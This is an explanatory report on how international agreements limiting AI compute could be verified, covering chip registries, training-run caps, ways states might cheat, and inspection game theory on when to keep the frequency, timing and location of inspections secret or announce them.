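# Secret and announced monitoring for international agreements on AI compute

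## What is an AI compute agreement, and what about its monitoring can be secret?

An AI compute agreement is a deal between states to limit, or at least track, the computing power used for artificial intelligence. AI compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Rival states are unlikely to hold back on trust alone, so each party needs a way to check the others. The party that checks is the inspector and the party being checked is the inspectee; in an agreement between rivals, each state is usually both. An inspector can monitor in secret, visit at random under published rules, or install instruments that everyone knows are running.

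### Why the rules would target chips

Regulating the models themselves would be more direct, but nobody can yet look inside a model and prove to a suspicious rival what it can do. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, calls current techniques inadequate for this and recommends starting with compute for five reasons. The most capable models need huge amounts of compute, and the amount used for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physically conspicuous. Governments can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

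Compute is only a proxy for what people worry about, which is what the models can do. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on arms control, the Canadian computer scientist Mark Daley points out that as training methods improve, a run that stays under the limit can produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. Some newer models also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run. Daley still defends training compute as a near-term target, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before anyone can deploy the result.

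Experts disagree about whether states could verify compliance with a compute rule. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that rules on AI work in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. The Scientific Advisory Board found less agreement about checks built into the hardware. The most optimistic experts expected production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought such checks were impossible.

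Proposals vary a good deal, but three simple rules cover most of the ground.

The first is a chip registry. Each party lists the advanced AI chips it holds and where they are, and updates the list when chips move, break or change hands. A registry does not limit anything by itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, prefers tracking chips to tracking data centres. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart gives two reasons: many data centres are never used to train AI, and the chip supply chain is easier to secure because it runs through bottlenecks.

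The second rule is a cap on the size of training runs, in total arithmetic operations. The size of a run is roughly

*operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of running*

A training run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and kept 40% busy for ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds), uses about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip registry supports a cap on training because the number of chips limits what their owner can train in a given time. A small number of hidden chips matters less than a large number, since a thousand would need about two and a half years to match that run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore covers only activity that uses thousands of chips for several months.

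A softer version of the cap requires only notice of large training runs. In Daley's hypothetical agreement, the United States and China must declare any training run above a threshold and allow monitoring of it, but may make it as large as they like. The Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the company supplying the computing power confirms the notice before granting access.

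The third rule is a ban on undeclared clusters. Any collection of AI chips above a certain size must be on a list, and an unlisted cluster breaks the rule whatever its owner does with it. A violation is much easier to prove than under a cap, where inspectors have to establish what the chips computed. Here they only need to show that the building exists and what is in it.

### What states had agreed by December 2026

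None of these rules appears to be in force between states. The closest equivalent is a set of understandings between the United States and China, whose leaders met three times in 2026 before December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings, in Beijing in May and Washington in September. At the Washington meeting, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet did not define what would count as an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC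 News, described a summit without major breakthroughs.

After the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account mentions no compute limit or inspection. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said that the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military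 AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Several firmer commitments exist, but they are not agreements between states. The most important for compute are American export controls. In November 2026, the most advanced chip they allowed China to buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. The controls apply across borders, but they are one country's law, and China has promised nothing under them. The Scientific Advisory Board also mentions AI safety audits under laws and initiatives in the EU, the United States and China. These audits rely partly on what developers report about themselves. Many developers have also published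 voluntary safety protocols, but Baker and colleagues cite cases in which leading companies fell short of them.

In the summer of 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An inspection regime for compute is therefore still at the design stage, and the evidence on how to run one has to come mostly from other fields.

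### Three ways to cheat

A state that signs one of these rules and wants to break it has three main options.

It can divert chips in transit. Diversion means moving controlled chips from a permitted owner or use to a forbidden one, and the journey from factory to data centre is a good opportunity to do this. For example, a crate sent to a licensed cloud company could end up with someone else while the registry still lists the chips at their official address.

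A party can build an undeclared site, a facility it leaves off the list of declared sites that it reports under the agreement. The chips for such a site often come from earlier diversion or from a domestic factory that underreports its output.

A party can also misuse a declared site by running a forbidden job on chips that are all where the registry lists them. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, as MIRI observes, so an operator can claim to be serving customers while training a model above the cap.

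Two other tricks combine these. An inspectee can split one large run among many smaller data centres, each below the threshold. Daley treats this as a different problem from a hidden cluster, because the inspector may see every site and still fail to add up their compute or work out who is responsible for the total. If the sites are declared, a split run misuses all of them. The other trick is to rent capacity abroad, which the Scientific Advisory Board flags as a way round checks that depend on where chips are. Renting for a forbidden run is also misuse if the host country belongs to the agreement and has declared its data centres. If the country is outside the agreement, the inspector faces something very close to an undeclared site.

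A state that uses better algorithms to train a stronger model within the compute cap still complies with the agreement, so neither secret nor open monitoring will show a violation. To limit such models, the parties would have to change the cap.

### Three kinds of monitoring

In covert monitoring, the inspector checks compliance without telling the party being inspected. People often confuse its two forms, stings and covert surveillance. In a sting, the inspector offers people a chance to break the rule and records who takes it. For example, an undercover agent might pose as a broker who sells AI chips without asking about export licences. In covert surveillance, the inspector only observes, for example by hiding a tracking device in a shipment.

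Trackers and stings produce different evidence. A tracker that ends up in the wrong country shows that somebody arranged a diversion without the inspector's help. A successful sting shows that a buyer was willing to cheat when the inspector supplied the opportunity, but that buyer might never have found a real seller. A sting can, however, expose an intention to cheat before any real chip has gone missing. Unlike trackers, stings also give traders who have heard of them reason to distrust genuine offers from smugglers.

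In an announced random inspection, the legal basis and frequency of visits are public, but the inspector draws the date and place at random and discloses them late. Declared continuous monitoring uses cameras, seals, sensors or on-chip functions that run all the time with the inspectee's knowledge. Engineers have proposed versions for data centres, from power meters to devices that read the traffic between chips.

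### Five things that can be secret

An inspector can keep at least five things about a monitoring programme secret from the inspectee: that the programme exists, how often it checks, when a particular check happens, whom or what it checks, and what technical method it uses. The inspector can keep some of these secret and publish the others, as the typical cases below show, so calling a programme "secret" is unclear without specifying which parts the inspectee does not know.

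| | Announced random inspection | Declared continuous monitoring | Known satellite, classified resolution | Sting in an acknowledged programme | Unacknowledged covert surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Public | Public | Public | Secret |
| Frequency | Public | Public | Roughly predictable from the orbit | Usually secret | Secret |
| Timing | Secret until short notice | Public | Roughly predictable from the orbit | Secret | Secret |
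| Targets | Secret until short notice | Public | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Methods | Public | Mostly public | Secret | Known in outline | Secret |

A random inspection has a secret date, but it is not covert monitoring in any useful sense, because the operator can calculate the detection probability (the chance that a violation, if somebody commits it, comes to light) as well as the inspector can. For example, a treaty might cover 60 declared data centres and provide for one visit a month, each to a different site, with the site and the day drawn by lot. The chance that a particular site is visited in a given year is then 12 in 60, or 20%. If an operator plans a forbidden run that lasts three months, three visits fall in that period, and the chance that one of them is to the right site is 3 in 60, or 5%. If inspectors on the spot recognise such a run four times in five, the detection probability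 is 4%. Keeping the date secret does prevent the operator from cleaning up the day before a visit.

Governments have bargained openly over the frequency of inspections. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but choosing it was a political judgement about how much doubt each side would accept. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

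Neither "covert" nor "declared" describes the satellite well. It belongs to what treaties call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals collection and other remote methods of checking compliance. The inspectee knows the satellite is up there and can predict roughly when it will pass, but doesn't know how sharp its pictures are or which places its operators care about. The five-part description fits better because it can list the satellite's existence as public and its methods and targets as secret.

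Keeping a monitoring method secret can both help and hinder whoever is monitoring. A government hiding a data centre has to guess what a satellite's camera can resolve. It may overestimate the camera and spend money on unnecessary concealment or give up the project, or it may underestimate the camera and be caught. The satellite's owner then has to choose between withholding the picture and revealing the camera's resolution by publishing it. Baker and colleagues make a related point about national intelligence work in general, which a state may be able to do alone but which third parties find hard to verify.

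Secret methods are much harder to defend for instruments inside the inspected party's own buildings, because that party will suspect that a sensor whose workings it cannot examine is a listening device. Daley argues that the inspected party should be able to confirm what a monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on, since data about compliance can also reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a state can mobilise its chips. The Scientific Advisory Board likewise wants several countries to audit the hardware and software together, to rule out back doors.

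### Deterrence, detection and assurance

The Scientific Advisory Board lists three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them and building confidence. They are easy to confuse because a good system does all three at once. Detection depends on what the monitoring can find. Deterrence means that an inspected party complies because it believes cheating would not be worthwhile. Building confidence, or assurance, means reassuring compliant parties that the others are complying too.

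Deterrence therefore depends on how likely a government thinks it is to be caught, and its estimate can be wrong. Suppose a forbidden training run is worth 10 units to a government, and getting caught would mean a loss of 50. A secret surveillance programme has a 60% chance of catching the run. If the government knew this, it would expect to lose 0.6 × 50 = 30 and would not attempt the run. But it does not know about the programme and puts its risk at 5%, so it expects to lose only 2.5 and goes ahead. Over many such cases, the programme catches six runs in ten but deters none. The other four succeed, whereas a government that knew the true odds would not have attempted any of the ten.

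A secret programme also provides no assurance, because the other parties to the agreement don't know it exists. A state that has kept the rule for years gets no credit for the clean record the programme has compiled. Conversely, monitoring can deter without detecting anything, as dummy cameras do for as long as people believe they are real.

Speed matters to all three. Daley observes that if a regime discovers a forbidden run only after the model exists and its owner has copied it, the discovery comes too late to warn the other side. Even a high probability of detection may then be of little use to the states that relied on it.

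A wholly secret programme is also hard to conceal if its owner acts on the findings. Each seizure or public accusation gives the inspectee a clue and gradually raises its estimate above 5%. An inspector who wants the deterrent effect from the start can acknowledge that the programme exists and keep the targets, dates and methods secret. The remaining question is whether the inspector gains or loses by publishing the frequency of monitoring.

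## Why can it pay to announce how often inspections happen?

An inspector gains by announcing how often it will inspect if it can inspect often enough to deter cheating. If it can't, the announcement only shows the other side that cheating is worth the risk. Both results come from inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control studies in the early 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal as an inspection scheme that leads the inspected party to comply even though it may want to cheat and would do so strategically.

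### How many visits are enough

Suppose a state can comply or cheat during some period, and the inspector either visits or stays away. Complying is worth 0 to the state. Undetected cheating brings a gain of *g*, and getting caught brings a loss of *L*. If the inspector visits with probability *p* and a visit always finds the violation, cheating is worth on average

*(1 − p) × g − p × L*

The state cheats when this is above zero, which happens when *p* is below

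*g / (g + L)*

With g = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 1/5. At that rate, a cheat gains 1 four times in five and loses 4 one time in five, so it breaks even on average. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty.

*L* is a net loss, equal to the penalties minus the value of anything the cheat keeps. If a government gains 10 from a forbidden training run, keeps the model after getting caught and suffers penalties of 50, its net loss is 40 and its threshold is also 20%.

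Real inspections miss things. If a visit finds an existing violation with probability *d*, the detection probability is p × d, and the inspector has to visit more often to compensate:

*p ≥ g / (d × (g + L))*

When *d* = 0.5, the threshold in the example doubles to 40%. When *d* is below 0.2, the formula gives a required probability above 100%, so even a visit in every period would not deter cheating. The inspector then needs better instruments or a heavier penalty.

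In the earlier example of a treaty covering 60 declared data centres, one random visit a month has a 4% chance of catching a three-month run. That deters only a government whose loss if caught would be at least 24 times its gain from cheating undetected. If the loss is four times the gain, deterrence requires a 20% chance of detection, which takes five visits a month. Those 15 visits over three months have a 25% chance of reaching the right site, where inspectors recognise the run four times in five.

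Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator cheats in the way least likely to be detected, so a regime's overall detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 40% of forbidden runs at declared sites but only 5% of runs on smuggled chips, 5% is the figure to compare with the threshold.

### Why some cheating survives without a commitment

An inspector who decides each time whether to visit also has its own losses to consider. Suppose a visit reduces its payoff by 1, and a violation reduces it by 20 if undetected or by 10 if discovered early. The table shows the inspector's payoff first and the state's second.

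| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1, 0 | −11, −4 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −20, 1 |

In every cell, one side wishes it had done something else. If the state is sure to comply, the inspector would rather save the cost of a visit. If the inspector stays away, the state would rather cheat, and if the state cheats, the inspector would rather visit. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calls this a circular preference structure. The only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, is a mixed one in which both sides randomise. The inspector visits 20% of the time, which leaves the state indifferent between complying and cheating. The state cheats 10% of the time, because at that rate a visit prevents 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of harm on average, which equals the cost of the visit. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013)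 gives the general result that both inspection and non-compliance happen with positive probability in equilibrium.

Heavier penalties don't reduce cheating in this model. If *L* rises from 4 to 9, the inspector can visit 10% of the time instead of 20% and still leave the state indifferent between cheating and complying. The state still cheats 10% of the time, because its rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used this result to criticise what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent who adapts as a fixed risk. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat rain that way, but a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the police that way, because they adjust to what drivers do.

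Experiments only partly support this prediction. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarizes laboratory findings that higher punishments reduced inspection, as predicted, but also affected offenders' behavior more than the theory predicts. The result also depends on who receives the penalty. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, the share of passengers who dodge fares equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. A higher fine therefore reduces dodging, because the transport company collects it and has more reason to check. Sanctions between states rarely enrich the state that imposes them and often cost it something, so a treaty inspector has no such incentive.

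### What changes when the inspector commits first

Under inspector leadership, the inspector makes a binding public commitment to a randomised inspection plan before the state acts. If it announces a rate of 21%, the state would lose on average by cheating, so its best reply is to comply every time. The inspector's average loss is then 0.21, all from the visits, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium. The state gets 0 either way. Cheating falls from 10% to zero with almost the same number of visits.

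The extra percentage point is only a safety margin. At exactly 20% the state is indifferent between complying and violating, but von Stengel shows that in the only consistent solution it complies even there, because the inspector could otherwise secure compliance by announcing a slightly higher rate. Heavier penalties also become useful again, since with L = 9 the inspector can announce 11% and still expect full compliance.

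Announcing a rate below the threshold invites cheating. If an inspector publicly commits to 10% when the threshold is 20%, the state will cheat every time, at an average loss of 19.1. The inspector therefore has to estimate *g* and *L* and set the announced rate on the high side. An inspector who can't reach the threshold rate may do better by keeping the rate secret, but only while the state overestimates it.

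Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, explained why the inspector, rather than the inspectee, should lead by announcing its strategy. The inspector can openly announce its randomised plan, but the inspectee has already promised to comply, so it can't credibly bargain by announcing that it will break its word one time in ten. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, accept this as a reasonable assumption for arms control. Avenhaus and Morton Canty included a chapter on the idea, *Inspector Leadership* (1996), in their textbook on verification, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, concluded that leadership "applies naturally" to these problems.

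The same reasoning appears in computer security. *Audit Games* (2013) models a hospital that checks which employees have looked at patients' records. The hospital does better by committing to an audit plan than it does in any equilibrium without commitment. The paper also argues, drawing on cryptography, that a protection is fragile if it works only while the adversary doesn't know about it, so a good audit system should still work when everyone knows how it operates.

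### Running out of inspections

Treaties tend to give inspectors a fixed number of visits a year, so an inspectee can keep track of how many remain. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed this problem at the RAND Corporation in 1962 as a game with fewer inspections than periods. Von Stengel's version lets the inspectee cheat more than once for different rewards, as a state might steal nuclear material in several batches until it has enough for a bomb. The game ends if the inspector catches a violation. Otherwise it is recursive, meaning that after each period the players face a smaller version of the same game, with one fewer period and, if the inspector has just used an inspection, one fewer inspection.

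With *n* periods and *m* inspections left, the inspector should visit in the current period with probability

*s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)*

where *s(n, m)* is the sum, for *i* from 0 to *m*, of *C(n, i) × b^(m − i)*. Here *C(n, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*, and *b* is the penalty divided by the reward, or L/g.

Suppose a forbidden training run takes one quarter, the treaty allows one visit a year to the site, L/g is 4 and a visit always detects a run in progress. The formula then gives a 12.5% chance that the visit falls in the first quarter. The chance is the same for the second and third quarters, and 62.5% for the last. Under inspector leadership, the state complies until the visit. After that it can cheat without risk, and in 37.5% of years it still has at least one full quarter left.

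A 12.5% risk deters cheating in the first quarter, even though the threshold was 20%, partly because the state expects a safer opportunity. Cheating at once is worth 0.875 × 1 − 0.125 × 4 = 0.375, and waiting is worth the same because it offers a 37.5% chance of a free quarter later. A second annual visit cuts that chance to about 8%, and a third cuts it to under 1%.

Under von Stengel's plan, the inspector doesn't need to know whether the state cheated in the periods without a visit, because the best inspection probability depends only on how many periods and visits remain. This holds only if the penalty is proportional to what the state would have gained from the violation.

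A treaty covering 60 data centres, with one visit a month, each to a different site, has a version of the same flaw. If inspectors visit a site in January, its operator knows they won't be back before the next year. Drawing each month's site from all 60 would remove that guarantee.

Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections, using a public randomisation device, instead of the number of visits. If each quarter has an independent 20% chance of a visit, the state never knows in advance that a quarter is safe. This averages 0.8 visits a year, fewer than under the quota of one, which left many quarters that the state knew to be safe.

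The drawback of these draws is that the number of visits varies from year to year. The site gets no visit in 41% of years and three or more in about 3%. Governments that have to admit foreign inspectors like to know the maximum number of visits, as the Soviet and American haggling over three or seven in 1963 suggests. A cap that the draws rarely reach would do little harm. With a limit of three visits a year, the state could be sure of a quarter without inspection only if each of the first three draws called for a visit, which happens in 0.8% of years.

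Another way to keep an inspectee from counting inspections is to hide them. Avenhaus compares two versions of a year with one interim inspection and a thorough one at the end. If we ignore errors and false alarms, deterring an inspectee that sees the interim inspection requires a penalty of at least half the gain from a full year of undetected cheating. If the inspectee doesn't see it, a penalty of about 37% of that gain is enough. Inspectors can hide a check when they examine a random sample of stored records remotely, but not when they visit in person.

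### False alarms

An inspection can also accuse an innocent state, and this weakens deterrence, because complying no longer guarantees a quiet life. If a compliant state faces a false alarm with probability *α* and each one costs it *F*, the detection probability has to reach

*(g + α × F) / (g + L)*

With the earlier numbers, a 10% false-alarm rate and a cost of 2 per alarm, the threshold rises from 20% to 24%.

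False alarms give the inspector another reason not to visit a state that it expects to comply, since a visit could only lead to an embarrassing false accusation. In Avenhaus's model, full compliance is then impossible if the inspector is free to choose whether to verify. It becomes possible again when the model assumes that the inspector always verifies and announces in advance how sensitive its test will be. A more sensitive test catches more cheats but also accuses more innocent parties, so the inspector does best with the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters cheating.

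Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend this to checks repeated over time. Before the first period, the inspector announces which readings will set off an alarm. Avenhaus and Okada assume that an inspectee who cheats will use this knowledge to spread the diversion over time in the way that best avoids detection. The inspector picks the test that works best against this strategy. If the test has the right sensitivity, the inspectee still prefers to comply.

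They conclude that if it doesn't matter when the alarm comes, the inspector should fix an overall false-alarm rate and choose the test that misses the fewest violations at that rate, which is standard statistical practice. This helps an inspector that doesn't know what a rival government wants, because it needs to estimate that government's gains and losses only to set the rate.

If timing does matter, the useful measures are the average time until an alarm when the inspectee complies and when it cheats. For example, with a monthly test that has a 2% false-alarm rate and a 25% chance of catching a violation, an honest site would face a false alarm every 50 months on average, and a violation would go undetected for four months on average. That is longer than a three-month training run, although the test would catch 58% of such runs before they finished.

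Announcing the alarm rule also has a political use. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings among the broader challenges for AI agreements, and parties that agree in advance which readings count as an alarm have less to argue about afterwards.

### Would the inspector keep its promise?

If the announcement works, the state complies, and every visit then wastes money in the short run. An inspector who was free to skip visits would start doing so, and a state that foresaw this would start cheating again. Von Stengel acknowledges that the result for inspector leadership requires an inspector who can commit to the announced frequency.

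The usual remedy is to take the decision away from the inspector. A treaty can set the inspection rate, fund the inspectorate in advance and require it to carry out every visit selected by a random draw. Avenhaus and Okada report that various international safeguards systems already do something similar by telling inspectees the inspection procedure beforehand.

The threat to punish must also be credible, or *L* will not deter cheating. Gan (2026) examines this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. If either country discovers that the other has made secret progress, it restarts its own development. Gan sets the value of cooperation at 2.5, of a successful secret advance at 3.2 and of an open race at 1. Cheating can therefore gain 0.7 (*g*) or lose 1.5 (*L*), and g/(g + L) gives 32%, the detection probability that Gan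 finds sufficient. These payoffs are illustrative, so 32% is not an estimate for any real agreement. But the example shows that monitoring can deter cheating even if a country that did cheat would succeed 68% of the time.

In Gan's main example, the leader's threat to restart is credible because racing is worth 1 to the leader, while sitting still as the rival advances is worth only 0.6. The threat is not credible at first when the risks of catastrophe are much higher, as in the scenario behind the model. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower until about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly. A treaty that relies on this kind of response would need a milder penalty that governments would actually impose.

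Gan's model also suggests that a published inspection rate should rise over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats after two years needs only 5.7 months to catch up, compared with 12 months for one that cheats at the start. The monitoring needed to deter cheating roughly doubles over those two years. After about 19 months in the example, it costs more than either country would willingly pay. A treaty could publish a schedule of rising inspection rates, but the parties would have to find cheaper monitoring to sustain it for long.

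### Can the inspectee check the draw?

An inspectee may suspect that the inspector is choosing sites for espionage and calling the choice random. Other parties may suspect that the inspector is visiting less often than it promised. Watching the visits can't quickly confirm or rule out either suspicion, because under the quarterly draws even an honest inspector often makes no visits for a whole year.

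Maschler and von Stengel imagine a roulette wheel with a probability that both sides can verify. Two governments could get the same effect with sealed numbers. Before each quarter, the inspector seals a number from 1 to 5, and the state then names a number in the same range. If the two add up to 5 or 10, the inspector visits. The state can't tell whether a visit is coming because it hasn't seen the sealed number, and the inspector can't rig the result because it chose first. Opening the seal at the end of the quarter shows whether the inspector skipped a required visit or made one the draw didn't call for. How long the place and date should stay hidden is a separate choice.

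A fair draw can still fail if inspectees see the inspectors coming. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. In Avenhaus's equilibrium, fines should have covered the full cost, and the inspectors were checking roughly the share of passengers his formula recommended. One explanation Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away before the check.

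### Is a state a single rational player?

Officials and political scientists have often objected that game theorists treat a state as a potential cheat even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that to show compliance is a state's best choice, one has to work out what the state would get by cheating. Assuming that a state could cheat is therefore part of the proof and doesn't imply that any state intends to.

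A harder objection is that states don't decide as one person. A laboratory or a ministry may start a forbidden run while the rest of the government bears the consequences. Gan's model doesn't solve for the choices of governments and their domestic laboratories together. The formula still applies, but with the gains and losses of whoever makes the decision. If a laboratory would gain 1 and expects to lose only 1, because its government would absorb most of the sanctions, its threshold is 50% instead of 20%. The parties can inspect more often, or require each government to punish its own violators heavily enough to bring the threshold back down.

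Some researchers replace the player who calculates the best strategy with a population in which successful strategies spread. *Inspection and crime prevention* takes this evolutionary approach, and *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) applies evolutionary game theory to the puzzle about penalties. These models suit a regulator with thousands of companies better than a treaty between two governments, where there is no large population for a strategy to spread through.

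## When should the place and time of a check be made public?

An inspector that has published how often it will visit still has to decide whether to reveal where and when. If it has too few staff to deter cheating everywhere, it can sometimes deter more cheating by revealing where they will be, even though the inspectee then knows where it can cheat unobserved. For AI compute, the choice depends mostly on how easily the inspectee can move a violation to a place or time that nobody is watching.

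### Lazear's rule

Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out the basic rule using the example of police on a road. Suppose there are *Z* miles of road and *G* police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. Speeding on a mile is worth *V* to a driver, and the fine is *K*. If the police choose their positions at random and keep them secret, the chance of meeting an officer on any given mile is G/Z, so the average cost of speeding there is

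*K × G / Z*

Every mile looks the same to the driver, who therefore speeds on all of them if this cost is below *V* and on none if it is above. If the police announce their positions, the driver slows down on the *G* watched miles, as long as the fine exceeds the benefit, and speeds on the rest. Announcing is therefore better when

*K × G / Z < V < K*

and secrecy is better when K × G / Z is greater than *V*.

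Suppose a treaty covers 100 data halls, the large rooms in data centres that hold the chips. One inspector can watch one hall, cheating in a hall is worth 1 to the state that owns it, and the penalty is 5. A state that gets caught keeps the gain, so its net loss is 4 and the threshold for deterrence is the same 20% as in the earlier examples. With 10 inspectors at secret locations, the average penalty for cheating in a hall is 0.5, which is less than the gain, so the state cheats in all 100. If the inspector announces the locations, the state complies in those 10 halls. With 21 inspectors at secret locations, the average penalty rises to 1.05 and the state complies everywhere. Announcing the locations would then be a mistake, because the state would comply in only those 21 halls.

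Lazear also considers a middle course, in which the inspector announces which sites it may check and which it will not, then picks at random from the first group. In 2004, for example, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers on 250 miles of Interstate 80 over the Fourth of July weekend. In the treaty example, 10 inspectors who choose in secret from a published list of 49 halls have just over a 20% chance of visiting each one, which is enough to make the state comply in all 49. The table shows the number of halls in which the state complies under each policy.

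| Inspectors | Locations secret | Locations announced | Secret choice from a published list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 49 |
| 19 | 0 | 19 | 94 |
| 21 | 100 | 21 | 100 |

An inspectorate that measures its success by how many violations it catches has a reason to ignore this rule. With 10 inspectors, it would catch 10 violations if it kept the locations secret and none if it announced them, even though announcing them leaves fewer violations overall. Lazear finds the same conflict in tax collection. When auditors are scarce, surprise audits deter nobody but bring in more money than announced ones, because the fines are larger than the unpaid tax.

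### One unwatched hall may be enough

A cap on training runs differs from a speed limit because a state that wants one forbidden model needs only one forbidden run. On a road, every mile without speeding makes driving a little safer. If the run fits in a single hall and the inspector announces which 10 of the 100 halls it will watch, the state uses one of the other 90. The published list of 49 doesn't help either, since it leaves 51 free. Ten inspectors at secret locations don't deter the state, because a 10% risk is too low, but they have a 10% chance of finding the run, and announcing their locations gives up that chance without any benefit.

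Secrecy works better if the run needs several halls, because a visit to any one of them exposes it. With 10 inspectors at secret locations, the chance of catching a run is 19% if it uses two halls, 27% if it uses three and 67% if it uses ten. Deterrence requires a 20% chance, so 10 inspectors are enough to deter any run that needs three halls or more, which is half the number needed to protect every hall separately. If the locations are public, the chance is zero as long as there are enough unwatched halls to hold the run.

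A published list of the halls that may be inspected can still work if only some halls could host the run. Suppose 40 of the 100 have enough chips of the right kind. Ten inspectors who choose from those 40 have a 25% chance of visiting each one, which deters the state, and announcing that the other 60 won't be inspected doesn't weaken the deterrent. This assumes the state can't link several of the smaller halls to do the same job.

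A chip registry is more like Lazear's road. Each hall whose contents match the register reduces the number of chips that could have gone missing. Protecting 49 halls out of 100 is worthwhile even if the state cheats in the other 51, because it can't divert more chips than those 51 hold.

### How people respond to a higher risk

Lazear's simplest model assumes that everyone stops cheating at the same level of risk. In practice people differ, and *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows how this affects the choice between spreading checks evenly and concentrating them. In its example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 will commit one unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain of a check and 50 people offend. Now suppose that half of each type of citizen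 has blue eyes and half has brown. If the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 blue-eyed people who are willing to commit a crime offend.

How police should distribute their checks depends on how the share of offenders changes with the risk of a check. If the first small increases in risk deter the most people, the police should spread their checks evenly. If people hardly react until the risk is high, the police should divide them into a group with a high risk of a check and a group with a low risk, and tell people which group they are in. They never need more than two groups. Eeckhout and colleagues criticise Lazear's version for leaving the low-risk group with no risk, because a small risk for that group can reduce offending further.

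They applied the theory to speeding in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The police announced in newspapers, on the radio and online that they would monitor a particular 30 to 40 kilometre section of motorway during a six-hour period. They didn't say which direction they would watch or for how long, and they hid the radar. Drivers on an announced section had a 20–24% chance of passing the radar, compared with 1–2% at other times.

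The announcements reduced the share of drivers who were speeding by 5.0–15.5% on the A10, 8.0–18.7% on the A14 and 1.9–8.6% on the R4, depending on the statistical model. Speeding therefore fell by less than a fifth, although the risk rose more than tenfold. These are proportional reductions from a low starting point, since only about 3% to 5% of drivers were speeding fast enough to get a ticket.

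The police behaved roughly as the theory recommends. When their budget for issuing tickets more than doubled, they made many more announcements and kept the risk in each group about the same. The data show that announcements reduced speeding on the announced sections. But Eeckhout and colleagues couldn't observe how people would have driven if the police had spread the same radar time evenly, so the claim that announcements reduced speeding overall depends on the model.

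Evidence from India also suggests that people react most when a check is nearly certain. In *Surprise! When do they work best for auditors?*, Wong studied officials who ran a public employment programme in the state of Jharkhand from 2016 to 2019. Auditors visited the officials in random order and didn't return to anyone until they had finished the round. Officials could therefore relax just after an audit, but those still waiting near the end of the round could be almost sure that the auditors were coming.

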